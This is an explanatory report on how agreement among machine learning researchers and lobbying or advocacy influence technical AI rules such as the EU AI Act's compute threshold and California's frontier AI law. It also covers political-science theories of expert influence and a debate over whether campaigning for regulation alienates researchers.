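# How expert consensus among machine learning researchers shapes technical AI policy, and how lobbying and advocacy affect it

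## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with systems that learn from data, and most of the AI now in public use comes from it. In the 2020s governments began to write rules for the most capable of these systems. Technical AI policy consists of rules that depend heavily on technical judgement, such as how much computation makes a model worth inspecting, which tests its developer must run, which incidents the developer must report, and how well it must guard the model against theft. A common view in AI governance is that governments lack enough expertise of their own, so they settle these questions by following what machine learning researchers agree on and what organised outsiders press for. People who hold this view often warn that campaigning for regulation may turn researchers against it and so weaken the agreement on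 which the law depends.

In this report, a machine learning researcher is anyone who publishes on learning systems or builds them, in a university, a company or a public body. The definition is broad because a professor and an engineer at an AI company may know the same things but have quite different stakes in a law. Safety law means binding rules meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, so a voluntary testing standard is technical AI policy but not safety law. Lobbying is a direct attempt by an organised interest to influence officials' decisions. Advocacy is broader and includes any effort, public or private, to win support for a policy. A newspaper advertisement and a meeting with a senator's staff are both advocacy, but only the meeting is lobbying.

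### One rule, taken apart

*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is an example of technical AI policy. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The model is then classed as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, deliberately attack it to find weaknesses (adversarial testing) and report serious incidents. These duties fall mainly on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

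This rule rests partly on assumptions about matters of fact, or at least of expert judgement, such as whether the amount of computation tracks what a model can do, whether an outsider can check the developer's count, and which tests would reveal a dangerous ability and how often they would miss one. Specialists disagree even about using compute as a measure. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found that some researchers favour compute thresholds if governments execute them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. Anyone with the training records can measure compute reliably, but it may be a weak indicator of danger. Figures on how people use a model after release are a better indicator, but they are hard to collect.

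Other parts of the rule are political, and no experiment will settle them. Somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, who pays for testing, and whether burdening several harmless models is worse than letting one dangerous model through.

The number itself mixes the two. Under Article 51 the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, which seems to be a technical judgment. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent researchers, also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification. An official could have raised the threshold for either reason, and the text of the law would have been the same. According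 to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider may already try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

California's frontier AI law, as the National Law Review describes it, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the European figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European duties but not the Californian ones. The heaviest obligations apply only to developers whose gross revenues, including those of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains this test as a way of reaching "well-resourced" developers. Revenue indicates who can bear the cost of the obligations but doesn't directly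 measure what a model can do. The department must advise the legislature each year on whether to change these definitions, and the State of California's list of agency reports gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first report. Under the statute text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider input from academics, industry and the open-source community, and whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

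### Three things that go by the name of consensus

Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. This report uses "expert consensus" in the same sense. In political argument, "consensus" is used much more broadly, and at least two weaker things are regularly mistaken for expert consensus.

If a poll finds that 60% of responding researchers favour mandatory testing, that majority may be very useful to a legislator as information about opinion, but its members need not share any evidence or even any reason for their view. The figure may also suffer from nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. A signed letter is weaker evidence than a poll in that readers can see who signed but not how many people declined or never received it. It is stronger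 in that each signer takes a public position under his or her own name. Because drafters know that signing is a public commitment, they tend to choose wording that many people can accept for different reasons, so a long list of names may conceal disagreement about what the government should do.

The usual model for an assessed body of evidence is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who meet repeatedly in working groups and decide by reasoned agreement, without voting. When they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary of likelihoods, and dissenting comments are recorded. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

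Bommasani concedes that the procedure has a known weakness. Groups that must agree tend to settle on quantified expected outcomes and play down extreme possibilities, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A safety law aimed at rare catastrophes may therefore lack the backing of a formal consensus for a long time. In 2025 Bommasani knew of no established process for forming consensus on AI policy. He regarded the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed, as a synthesis of evidence rather than a consensus process, and he proposed that NeurIPS, the large annual machine learning conference, take on that role. He thought researchers might agree on which evaluations to trust, but he considered whether it is good to regulate AI at present a question of broader ideological stance.

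### Why governments look outside

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared what AI policy documents from the EU, the United States and China assumed with what the field could then do, and repeatedly found that the necessary tools did not exist. Both the EU and the US expected developers to report large training runs, but nobody had a method to verify that such a run was taking place. The AI Act called for evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but a wide range of risks had no evaluations, and researchers doubted how far they could trust the ones that existed. Chinese rules required providers to prevent the spread of "negative information", though no technique could make a model follow set values all the time. Reuel and colleagues wanted more research on these gaps and more technical people in government. They also said that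 value-laden decisions would remain.

A year earlier, Neel Guha and colleagues had raised a related worry in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), which examined whether a government could carry out four popular proposals: mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Licensing, for instance, needs an agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release, which would take months or years to establish. It might also entrench the few companies able to afford it. The researchers doubted that officials could apply a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" uniformly without clear guidance, because turning it into a test is not straightforward and involves value judgements. They worried most that legislators relied for expertise on the handful of self-interested companies that knew about the risks. This invites regulatory capture, in which an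 industry bends rules or regulators towards its own interests. They preferred adverse event reports and third-party audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring many more staff.

Both papers are partly out of date. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order that Reuel and colleagues analysed. California law now requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to frontier models and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover.

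The shortage of tools and people has been harder to fix. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems and then a second one in August. Legislators gave that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, the last of which will now apply from August 2028. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give a company the same legal presumption of compliance as following a standard. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that will evaluate frontier models has 36 people. A unit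 of that size will have to rely on outside researchers for much of its judgement, and many of them work for the companies being evaluated.

### Four links

The common view runs together four claims about cause and effect. They need separate tests, because evidence for one does little for the others.

One is that researchers' agreement moves policy. If it does, rules should change more often, or sooner, when specialists agree on the change than when they are divided over it. It would count against the claim if legislatures acted just as readily where the field is split, or if a rule stayed in place for years after specialists had agreed that it was wrong. The European threshold is a mild example of such a delay. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had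 not committed to one, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. This is weak evidence either way, because the Commission also had to consider legal predictability, and because governments wanted the change too, so a prompt update would not have shown that the experts caused it.

The claim is also that lobbying and advocacy change policy. A win for the side that spent more is not enough to show this, because organisations may well spend where they already expect to win. The claim would be doubtful if similar bills had similar outcomes regardless of the pressure on them, or if successive drafts of a bill did not move towards the side that applied more pressure.

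The claim that advocacy changes what researchers think is about opinion, so voting records can't test it. A test would require surveying the same researchers before and after a campaign, along with comparable researchers the campaign didn't reach. If neither group's opinions changed, or both groups' opinions changed in the same way, the campaign had no effect. The direction of any change also matters, because a campaign might win researchers over, and the warning about lost support is correct only if the campaign puts them off.

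Finally, researchers' attitudes may decide whether a law works once it has passed. Researcher buy-in means their willingness to accept, support and help carry out safety work and safety law. It may matter because researchers design the evaluations and are often the first to see something go wrong. A law that most researchers disliked but that still produced honest tests and prompt incident reports would be evidence against this claim. Perhaps employers comply because they fear fines, and researchers' private attitudes matter little.

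The warning holds only if campaigning lowers researchers' support and that support affects either whether laws pass or how they operate. Someone who thinks campaigns don't change researchers' opinions therefore has no reason to accept it, but someone who thinks legislators ignore researchers might, since researchers' support could still affect enforcement.

### The gain-of-function example

In 2022 participants in an online forum on AI risk debated whether policy was more promising than technical research. One commenter argued that measures with "low political salience and broad expert agreement" pass all the time. Salience here means how much attention voters and the press pay to an issue. The commenter said that officials kept asking what to do about AI and that experts had no answer or contradicted one another, and asked what would happen if the experts mostly agreed. A sceptic asked what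 the ban would be, in enough detail to be a law, and how any office would find staff who could identify dangerous code. The discussion then turned to gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. One participant thought a ban on it was nearly won because intellectuals were easy to persuade. Another replied that the United States had tried a moratorium that covered only federal funding, and that it was controversial and the government dropped it after three years.

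The summary was accurate. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported that the pause began on 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, and covered new funding for work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It halted 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. An expert board then commissioned a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment, and in December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review under eight criteria. Laboratory scientists interviewed for CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* were relieved. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for much more rigorous review, called the new framework "a small step forward", and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see it working before the pause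 ended.

The example is a weaker reply to the first commenter than it looks, because neither of the stated conditions held. Experts disagreed, and the experiments had been in the headlines since 2012. The example is stronger evidence against the idea that persuading intellectuals is enough.

New federal rules in 2024 brought more studies of risky pathogens under special review, but they were narrower than a draft that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). In July 2026 the director of the National Institutes of Health, Bhattacharya (2026), announced the first explicit prohibition on federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function work in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. He presented it as part of keeping a pledge from his confirmation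 hearing. The American microbiologists' society, ASM, objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The government adopted this strict technical rule over the objections of an organised body of specialists, so such rules don't require agreement among researchers, at least in biology and when a president's appointees want them.

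Whether the ban will work is less certain, and even its likely supporters have doubts. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who still advocates stricter controls, complained that the wording left room for anything "from too permissive to too restrictive".

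## Theories of why lawmakers follow experts and organised interests

Legislators vote on far more questions than they have time to study. Political scientists disagree about whom they rely on for help, and on what terms. Four of their theories apply directly to technical AI policy, though none was about AI, and they lead to different expectations about who will win policy disputes.

### Experts whom governments consult

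The theory closest to the common view is the political scientist Peter Haas's account of epistemic communities, which he described in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. These are networks of professionals whose expertise in some field gives them an accepted claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical programme for dealing with the problem.

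Such a network gains influence when officials cannot estimate the consequences of their choices. Officials don't always notice how little they understand, and they often seek help only after a crisis. The experts then explain the causes of the problem and the probable results of each option, which can change how officials see the country's interests. If some of the experts later take posts in ministries and regulatory bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas expected this influence to be especially strong when a government regulates something for the first time, because officials have no settled views to defend.

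He claimed less for the idea than people who borrow it usually do. He wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, policymakers usually decide on political merits. Officials may also consult experts to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame later. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had only slight and temporary influence. Expert agreement also does not always favour more rules. In talks on international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the talks collapsed.

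The definition also excludes most machine learning researchers. Haas classed economists as a profession because they share methods but not political commitments, though he thought a subgroup such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. By the same test, machine learning is a profession. A smaller group within it might qualify if its members agreed on how advanced AI could cause severe harm and on which tests would reduce the danger, even if they disagreed on other questions. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against their rivals.

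For technical AI policy, Haas's theory predicts that a fairly united network with people inside government will shape the first rules, especially after a shock, and that countries advised by the same network will adopt similar ones. Majority agreement among researchers in a poll would not be enough to have this influence. The theory is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the concept had hardly developed since 1992 and that most of the research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists, which can't show how often experts influence policy. Haas had recommended comparing countries where a network was active with countries where it was not, and looking at policy before and after.

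### Free help for legislators who already agree

Lobbying is hard to explain as a way of buying votes or changing minds, because lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them rather than undecided ones. The donations are also surprisingly small. One careful study of American farm bills found that farm groups raised their campaign donations by only $180 to win a vote during the 1985 debate, and by $130 in 1990. Think tanks with no money to donate also get meetings.

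*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) treats lobbying as a gift of labour and information. A legislator's office has limited effort to divide among the issues it cares about. Lobbyists add to that effort, without changing the office's priorities, by supplying policy analysis, drafting amendments and speeches, and reporting which colleagues are wavering.

Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist writes a speech on AI that would have taken the staff 10 hours, which gives the office the equivalent of 110 hours. If the office divides its time in the same proportions as before, it will spend one of the extra hours on AI and nine on everything else. An office that already spends half its time on AI would spend five of the extra hours on it. The lobbyist therefore gets the most additional work on AI by helping the strongest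 allies.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant than a simple gift, because the legislator's office has to contribute too. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and a staff member drops other work to develop it. The lobbyist's help makes each hour the office spends on the issue more productive, so the issue gains more than it would from a gift, but another issue may get less attention.

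Applied to AI, the theory implies that a company and a safety organisation will both work mainly with legislators who already agree with them, especially committee leaders, who can get more done with the same help. A small nonprofit that can write a workable definition of a frontier model may have considerable influence without donating anything. A bill's sponsor needs only a few competent people who share the sponsor's aim, not broad agreement among researchers.

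On this account, trying to change a legislator's mind makes sense only when the legislator has weak preferences, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. But if a public campaign makes voters care about an issue, legislators who agree with them will work harder on it and those who disagree may do less, even if no votes change. Roll-call votes therefore understate the effect of lobbying, because much of that effect is on how hard legislators work on a bill before the vote.

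The theory has held up reasonably well against its main rival, which treats lobbying as an exchange of favours. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, consider that rival view to be at odds with a large body of evidence. But lobbying can be unfair even without an exchange of favours. Hall and Deardorff point out that interests that can afford professional lobbyists still get more of a legislator's time, even when the legislator can honestly deny having been bought.

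### Proposals that are ready before the crisis

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is mainly about timing. Kingdon divided policymaking into three separate streams: problems that attract attention, policies that specialists are working on, and politics, which includes changes of government and public mood. The streams occasionally meet in a "policy window", a short period when major change is possible. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon designed the framework for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

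Attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so somebody must have prepared one in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many policy windows open but most close before anyone uses them. Haas described officials who respond to a crisis by seeking advice, whereas in Kingdon's account they have little time to seek any and take what is available.

If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital network, legislators might want to respond within weeks. They could pass a bill that already defined a reportable incident, named the agency that receives the reports and set the penalties, but they could not enact a statement by a thousand researchers that AI needs oversight. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that whoever has a text ready has an advantage, and that may be a company or a group with little support among researchers.

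The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding, which followed laboratory safety lapses, fits the policy window theory. Many other laws would fit it too, which is a problem for the theory, because a window is easy to identify after a law has passed. A proper test would also have to count the incidents that were not followed by a change in policy.

There is a little evidence on who puts AI on the agenda. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. They concluded that an academic elite was leading the debate. That seems a fair description of the opinion pages, but it is little evidence of who influences law. Sweden's main AI rules come from the European Union, so its politicians had less reason to write,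 and the academics were not necessarily machine learning researchers.

### Who wins when nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries, the rules that managers of large firms wanted prevailed, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper attributes this to the low salience of the issue. Few voters care about takeover law, so parties have little reason to develop their own expertise or oppose managers, as he argues in the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*. In his account, legislators and journalists defer to company managers because they seem to know the subject.

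The book illustrates this with a Dutch case. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, the Peters Committee set out in 1997 to write a voluntary code of corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from an association of companies that issue shares, from pension funds and from the Amsterdam stock exchange. Trade unions had no seat. Dutch companies then largely ignored the committee's forty recommendations. Scholars of finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper thought the managers had got what they most wanted by keeping their defences against hostile takeovers.

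Managers lose this advantage when the public starts to pay attention, as it did to accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed. Culpepper sums up the book in its last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, with the rule that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Culpepper and the forum commenter who thought that measures with low salience and broad expert agreement pass all the time both believe that officials defer to expertise when voters aren't paying attention. They disagree about whose expertise officials defer to. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) wrote that leaving issues to expert committees creates "an institutional bias in favor of business", because firms appoint many of the members and some members are managers themselves. He made an exception for issues on which businesses disagree.

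The two views therefore make opposite predictions only when the issue gets little public attention, researchers outside the companies agree on one answer, and the companies are united behind another. Suppose academics want independent auditors to check how much computation a developer has used, and every large developer prefers to report its own figures. If officials choose audits while the public is paying little attention, that supports the common view, whereas choosing self-reporting supports Culpepper's. When researchers and companies want the same rule, we can't tell from its adoption whom officials were following. If some developers also want audits, perhaps because they already pay for them and their rivals don't, a rule requiring audits would be compatible with both views.

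Machine learning makes the comparison harder because so many of its researchers work for the companies. A company scientist on a standards committee could be a member of an epistemic community or a representative of business. Haas suggested telling the two apart by how they respond when new evidence undermines their beliefs about cause and effect. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. He noted that atmospheric scientists employed by industry had stood by their findings on the ozone layer, even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. Whether company researchers belong to an epistemic community therefore depends on how they behave when their findings would cost their employer money.

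Culpepper argues that publicity is the most effective tool for campaigners with little money. But Haas, reviewing earlier work on cooperation between officials of different countries, noted that these officials' networks weakened as issues became more prominent and turned into ordinary high politics. A publicity campaign might therefore reduce the influence of both companies and specialists. Business can also win public contests. In Switzerland, united business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they helped to defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Public attention may also vary within AI policy, since voters may care a great deal about AI but have no opinion on how a regulator should count floating-point operations.

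### What three experts are worth

Suppose a legislator wants to know whether a proposed test would reliably detect a dangerous model. She starts by giving it a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Each expert she can ask is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. An expert is therefore 7/3 times as likely to endorse the test if it works as if it doesn't, so each independent endorsement should multiply her odds by 7/3. One endorsement raises her probability to 70%, and three raise it to about 93%, or odds of (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1.

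Now suppose that all three experts based their opinions on the same company report. After hearing from the first, she could predict what the other two would say whether or not the test works, so their endorsements add nothing and she should stay at 70%. Three hundred signatures on a letter would also add nothing if every signatory had relied on that report.

The lawmaker usually won't know whether the experts are independent or share a source. If she thinks the two equally likely, a unanimous endorsement should raise her confidence only to about 76%. That is much closer to the 70% justified by a shared source than to the 93% justified by independence, because unanimity is itself a reason to suspect a common source. Three independent experts who are each right 70% of the time all give the same answer only 37% of the time, while three who copy one source always do.

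Independence here means that the experts don't make the same mistakes for the same reason. Two engineers at rival companies who each ran their own tests may be more independent than two professors who read the same paper. This is a problem for Haas's theory, because the shared beliefs and standards that hold an epistemic community together also make its members' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. A formal assessment such as the IPCC's avoids this problem by pooling the evidence. Its conclusion is best treated as one source, which deserves great weight if it is right far more than 70% of the time.

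The arithmetic also shows why somebody might pay for the appearance of agreement. Suppose the legislator will support a costly rule only if she is at least 80% sure that the test works. One endorsement isn't enough, but two independent ones would bring her to 84%. A company or campaign with a single favourable analysis can win her support by getting a second expert to repeat it, provided she thinks the second expert reached the conclusion independently. The sponsor can do this without anyone lying, by finding researchers who are already convinced by the analysis and paying for their travel to the hearing.

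Opponents of the rule have an even easier task. If two of three independent experts endorse the test and the third rejects it, the rejection cancels one endorsement and the lawmaker's confidence falls back to 70%. *Merchants of Doubt*, a history cited in Waldman's *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (2026), describes how people misused scientific expertise in this way to sow doubt about a consensus, on subjects from tobacco smoke to global warming.

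Only experiments with officials can show whether legislators give less weight to experts who agree because they rely on the same source. If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbyists usually visit legislators who already agree with them. Such a legislator may still want the names of several experts to help persuade undecided colleagues.

### Whether lawmakers should defer to technologists

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, thinks officials rely too much on technical experts. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he counted 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee as technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He argues that such people understand how models work but have no special authority on AI's effects on wages, copyright or schools.

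Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that planned a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The argument for the resource was largely economic, that the cost of computing might keep everyone outside the big companies from innovating. Yet only two paragraphs of the task force's 104-page report set out that problem, and the rest described the resource itself. Mittelsteadt thought market research showed that computing costs were usually not a serious barrier. He didn't claim that the task force had failed, and the example isn't conclusive. Congress had asked for a study of how to create the resource, so economists might have written much the same report.

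Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, uses history to make a broader objection. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was twice as powerful as the physicists had predicted, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone they had calculated. All 23 crew members fell ill. American doctors said the men would recover within a month, but Japanese doctors doubted it, and one of the crew died that September.

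Some of this resulted from bad physics rather than too much deference. According to testimonies, the Americans had also ignored warnings about the wind, which were technical information too. The dispute between the doctors supports Waldman better, since American officials trusted their own specialists' calculations over evidence from the patients. He concludes that institutions and politics always filter expert advice, that knowing one part of a technology doesn't qualify someone to set policy for the whole, and that some uncertainties can't be resolved. In AI, a specialist in model evaluation may know how often a test misses a dangerous ability and still be a poor judge of what a hospital should do with the result.

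The two critics want different policies. Waldman favours precaution and opposes deregulation in the name of innovation. Mittelsteadt complained that technologists had helped to pull the British government away from its light-touch approach. Both object to computer scientists deciding alone whether to regulate, but that objection is not a reason for or against regulation itself.

The usual reply is that officials without expertise depend on whoever supplies it. A committee with fewer technologists still needs someone to explain what an evaluation measures. If no government employee can, a lobbyist will do it for free, as Hall and Deardorff describe, or the committee will trust company managers, as Culpepper found. Both critics partly agree. Waldman rejects the idea that any claim is as good as any other, and Mittelsteadt cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders saw significant gaps in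 their agencies' AI resources. Mittelsteadt would keep the technologists, add other specialists and train officials without a technical background.

The reply is a good argument for governments to employ their own specialists. A specialist whose salary doesn't depend on the answer could warn the legislator that her three endorsements all rely on one company's report.

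## The argument that campaigning for regulation loses researchers' support

Some people who worry about AI fear that campaigns against AI companies will make machine learning researchers less willing to take government jobs or work on safety elsewhere. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, made this case on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2022, after readers kept asking why people who thought AI might end the world weren't fighting the companies that built it.

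At the time, the two groups overlapped. People concerned about safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams. Alexander compared this to a world in which people at Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

### Oilmen and environmentalists

Alexander argues that safety work is short of AI researchers, and that most of those not already doing it are students, academics or contributors to open-source projects. In 2022 he thought these researchers were "neutral-to-positive" about safety and generally liked AI research. He asked whether, if safety advocates tried as hard as possible to prevent that research, researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life. He thought advocates could still convert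 a few people to safety work, but that it would be harder.

The companies might also withdraw their help. They were paying for safety teams, giving them access to the latest models, and listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results.

Alexander gave no evidence that researchers would react this way, and the comparison may exaggerate what they stand to lose. An oil worker may have to leave the trade if the wells close, but a machine learning researcher can use much the same skills to study why models fail. Still, people can resent an attack on work they love even when their jobs are safe.

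Alexander's argument is also narrower than the warning people draw from it, because he had in mind an all-out attempt to stop AI research. He was open to government-backed safety standards. If nothing else worked, he would even have accepted rules that let only three big companies do advanced research, slowly and carefully, though he hated the idea. By his standard, a campaign for incident reports would hardly count as an attempt to stop research.

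He also objected that shaming AI companies would mostly slow the ones that cared about safety, and their lead would pass to Facebook or to China. This objection doesn't depend on researchers' opinions, so it would apply even if they ignored the campaign.

### Whether asking for caution is an attack

Katja Grace replied four months later in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which also quotes a stronger version of the argument from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher. Byrnes thought that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". His version covers ordinary lawmaking, so it is closer than Alexander's to the warning.

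Grace answered that researchers probably don't want to destroy the world, and that many of them already consider AI a serious danger, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She accepted that the people who control AI development might respond badly, but thought advocates should describe this as a risk of punishment rather than talk as if they were betraying someone.

Researchers who agree that AI is dangerous may still reject a particular remedy, such as a licensing bill, if they think it would do nothing to prevent extinction. Grace's most relevant example is early research on recombinant DNA, where the researchers organised a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Scientists will sometimes accept limits on work they enjoy, but these researchers chose the limits themselves and might have responded very differently to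 a campaign by outsiders.

She also asked who "we" referred to. If a campaign would be a betrayal only when safety researchers ran it, then trade unions or parents' groups, which have no friendships with AI companies to lose, could run it instead. This would work only if researchers could tell the campaigners from the safety specialists.

### Who would run the regulator

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was more concerned with what happens after the public demands a law. During a 2023 debate about pausing AI, he described two ways the safety community might develop. In one, it becomes the community that knows the most about the latest models. The best young researchers come for the ideas and the hackathons, and when the public wants regulation, many competent people are ready to staff the new institutions. In the other, it comes to resemble the environmental movement, which has a broad reach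 but alienates many of the most capable people in the relevant fields. Activists exaggerate the risks of existing models and obstruct useful safety research. The resulting laws are "messy and full of holes" because the movement cares more about making a statement than about details.

Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures. His evidence was a few anecdotes, including one about a friend whom someone in a safety group had called "worse than Hitler". These can't show how many researchers such behaviour puts off. He asked people to look for ways of campaigning that kept the first future possible, not to stop campaigning.

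Another participant rewrote the scenarios with the opposite endings. In this version, technical researchers might make steady progress but achieve too little too late, while drawing more talent into building AI. A movement like the environmental one might build broad coalitions, make AI central to national legislation and move hundreds of billions of dollars into research. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at winning money for renewable energy. He doubted that the same would work for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because lack of money limited that research less and its progress was harder to measure.

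The two sides disagree about whether a regulator is more likely to lack willing experts or the money to pay them. A bigger budget would help the EU's small evaluation unit a great deal if good evaluators wanted the work but could earn far more at a company, but it wouldn't help much if they refused to apply.

Grace thought expertise mattered less when the aim was delay, because rules written by people who don't understand an industry often slow it down. That is plausible for a moratorium, but the quality of a mandatory test depends on the expertise of the people who design it. Researchers' support therefore matters more for technical AI policy than for a plain ban.

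### The case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht worried less about researchers than about the officials they advise. He wrote it in September 2025, when the protest group PauseAI was growing and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two early writers on AI risk, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht thought a movement built by safety advocates would endanger safety policy's two assets, genuine public support and the credibility of its experts.

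Leicht argued that a movement holds together by repeating the same demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count road deaths. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so leaders would struggle to justify a new demand, and the movement would drift towards more popular causes such as hostility to technology companies. Leicht gave a training threshold of around 10^25 operations as one example of a demand that had already become unworkable. The EU has been slow to revise the same figure, so regulators can keep an outdated threshold even without a mass movement behind them.

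On public support, Leicht pointed to the 2025 vote in which 99 US senators struck down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon had led the opposition to the moratorium, and Leicht thought it worked because it looked genuine. If safety groups had visibly organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. This argument counts against building a movement but not against public pressure, which Leicht himself called instrumental in one of the few recent victories.

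Leicht expected opponents to blame careful specialists for the worst behaviour of protesters. Much research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, as long as people see the two as clearly distinct. Leicht doubted people would make that distinction in this case, partly because the same donors were likely to fund both. He preferred narrow groups with a constituency of their own, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material.

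Campaigners can also lose specialists' respect by getting things wrong. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes a campaign page that predicted criminals would probably use AI to hack almost everything and shut down the internet. The post's author thought a cybersecurity expert would reject the story, partly because criminals have little reason to want the internet shut down, and the group made some changes after hearing this. The author has since had second thoughts about parts of the post. Campaigners can easily prevent this kind of loss of support by asking an expert to read the page first.

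### Research or political will

In mid-2026 the head of a French AI safety organisation argued that the bottleneck was political will rather than research. One piece of evidence was a set of ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. The best company scored 35%, but a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%. Closing that gap requires pressure on the companies but no new discoveries. Some of the remaining 41 points may well require research.

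The French author also thought advocacy had too few people. In 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group estimated that about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates worked on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The French author wanted the numbers to be closer to equal, or even three advocates for each researcher. Both ran organisations that would benefit from such a shift, as the French author acknowledged.

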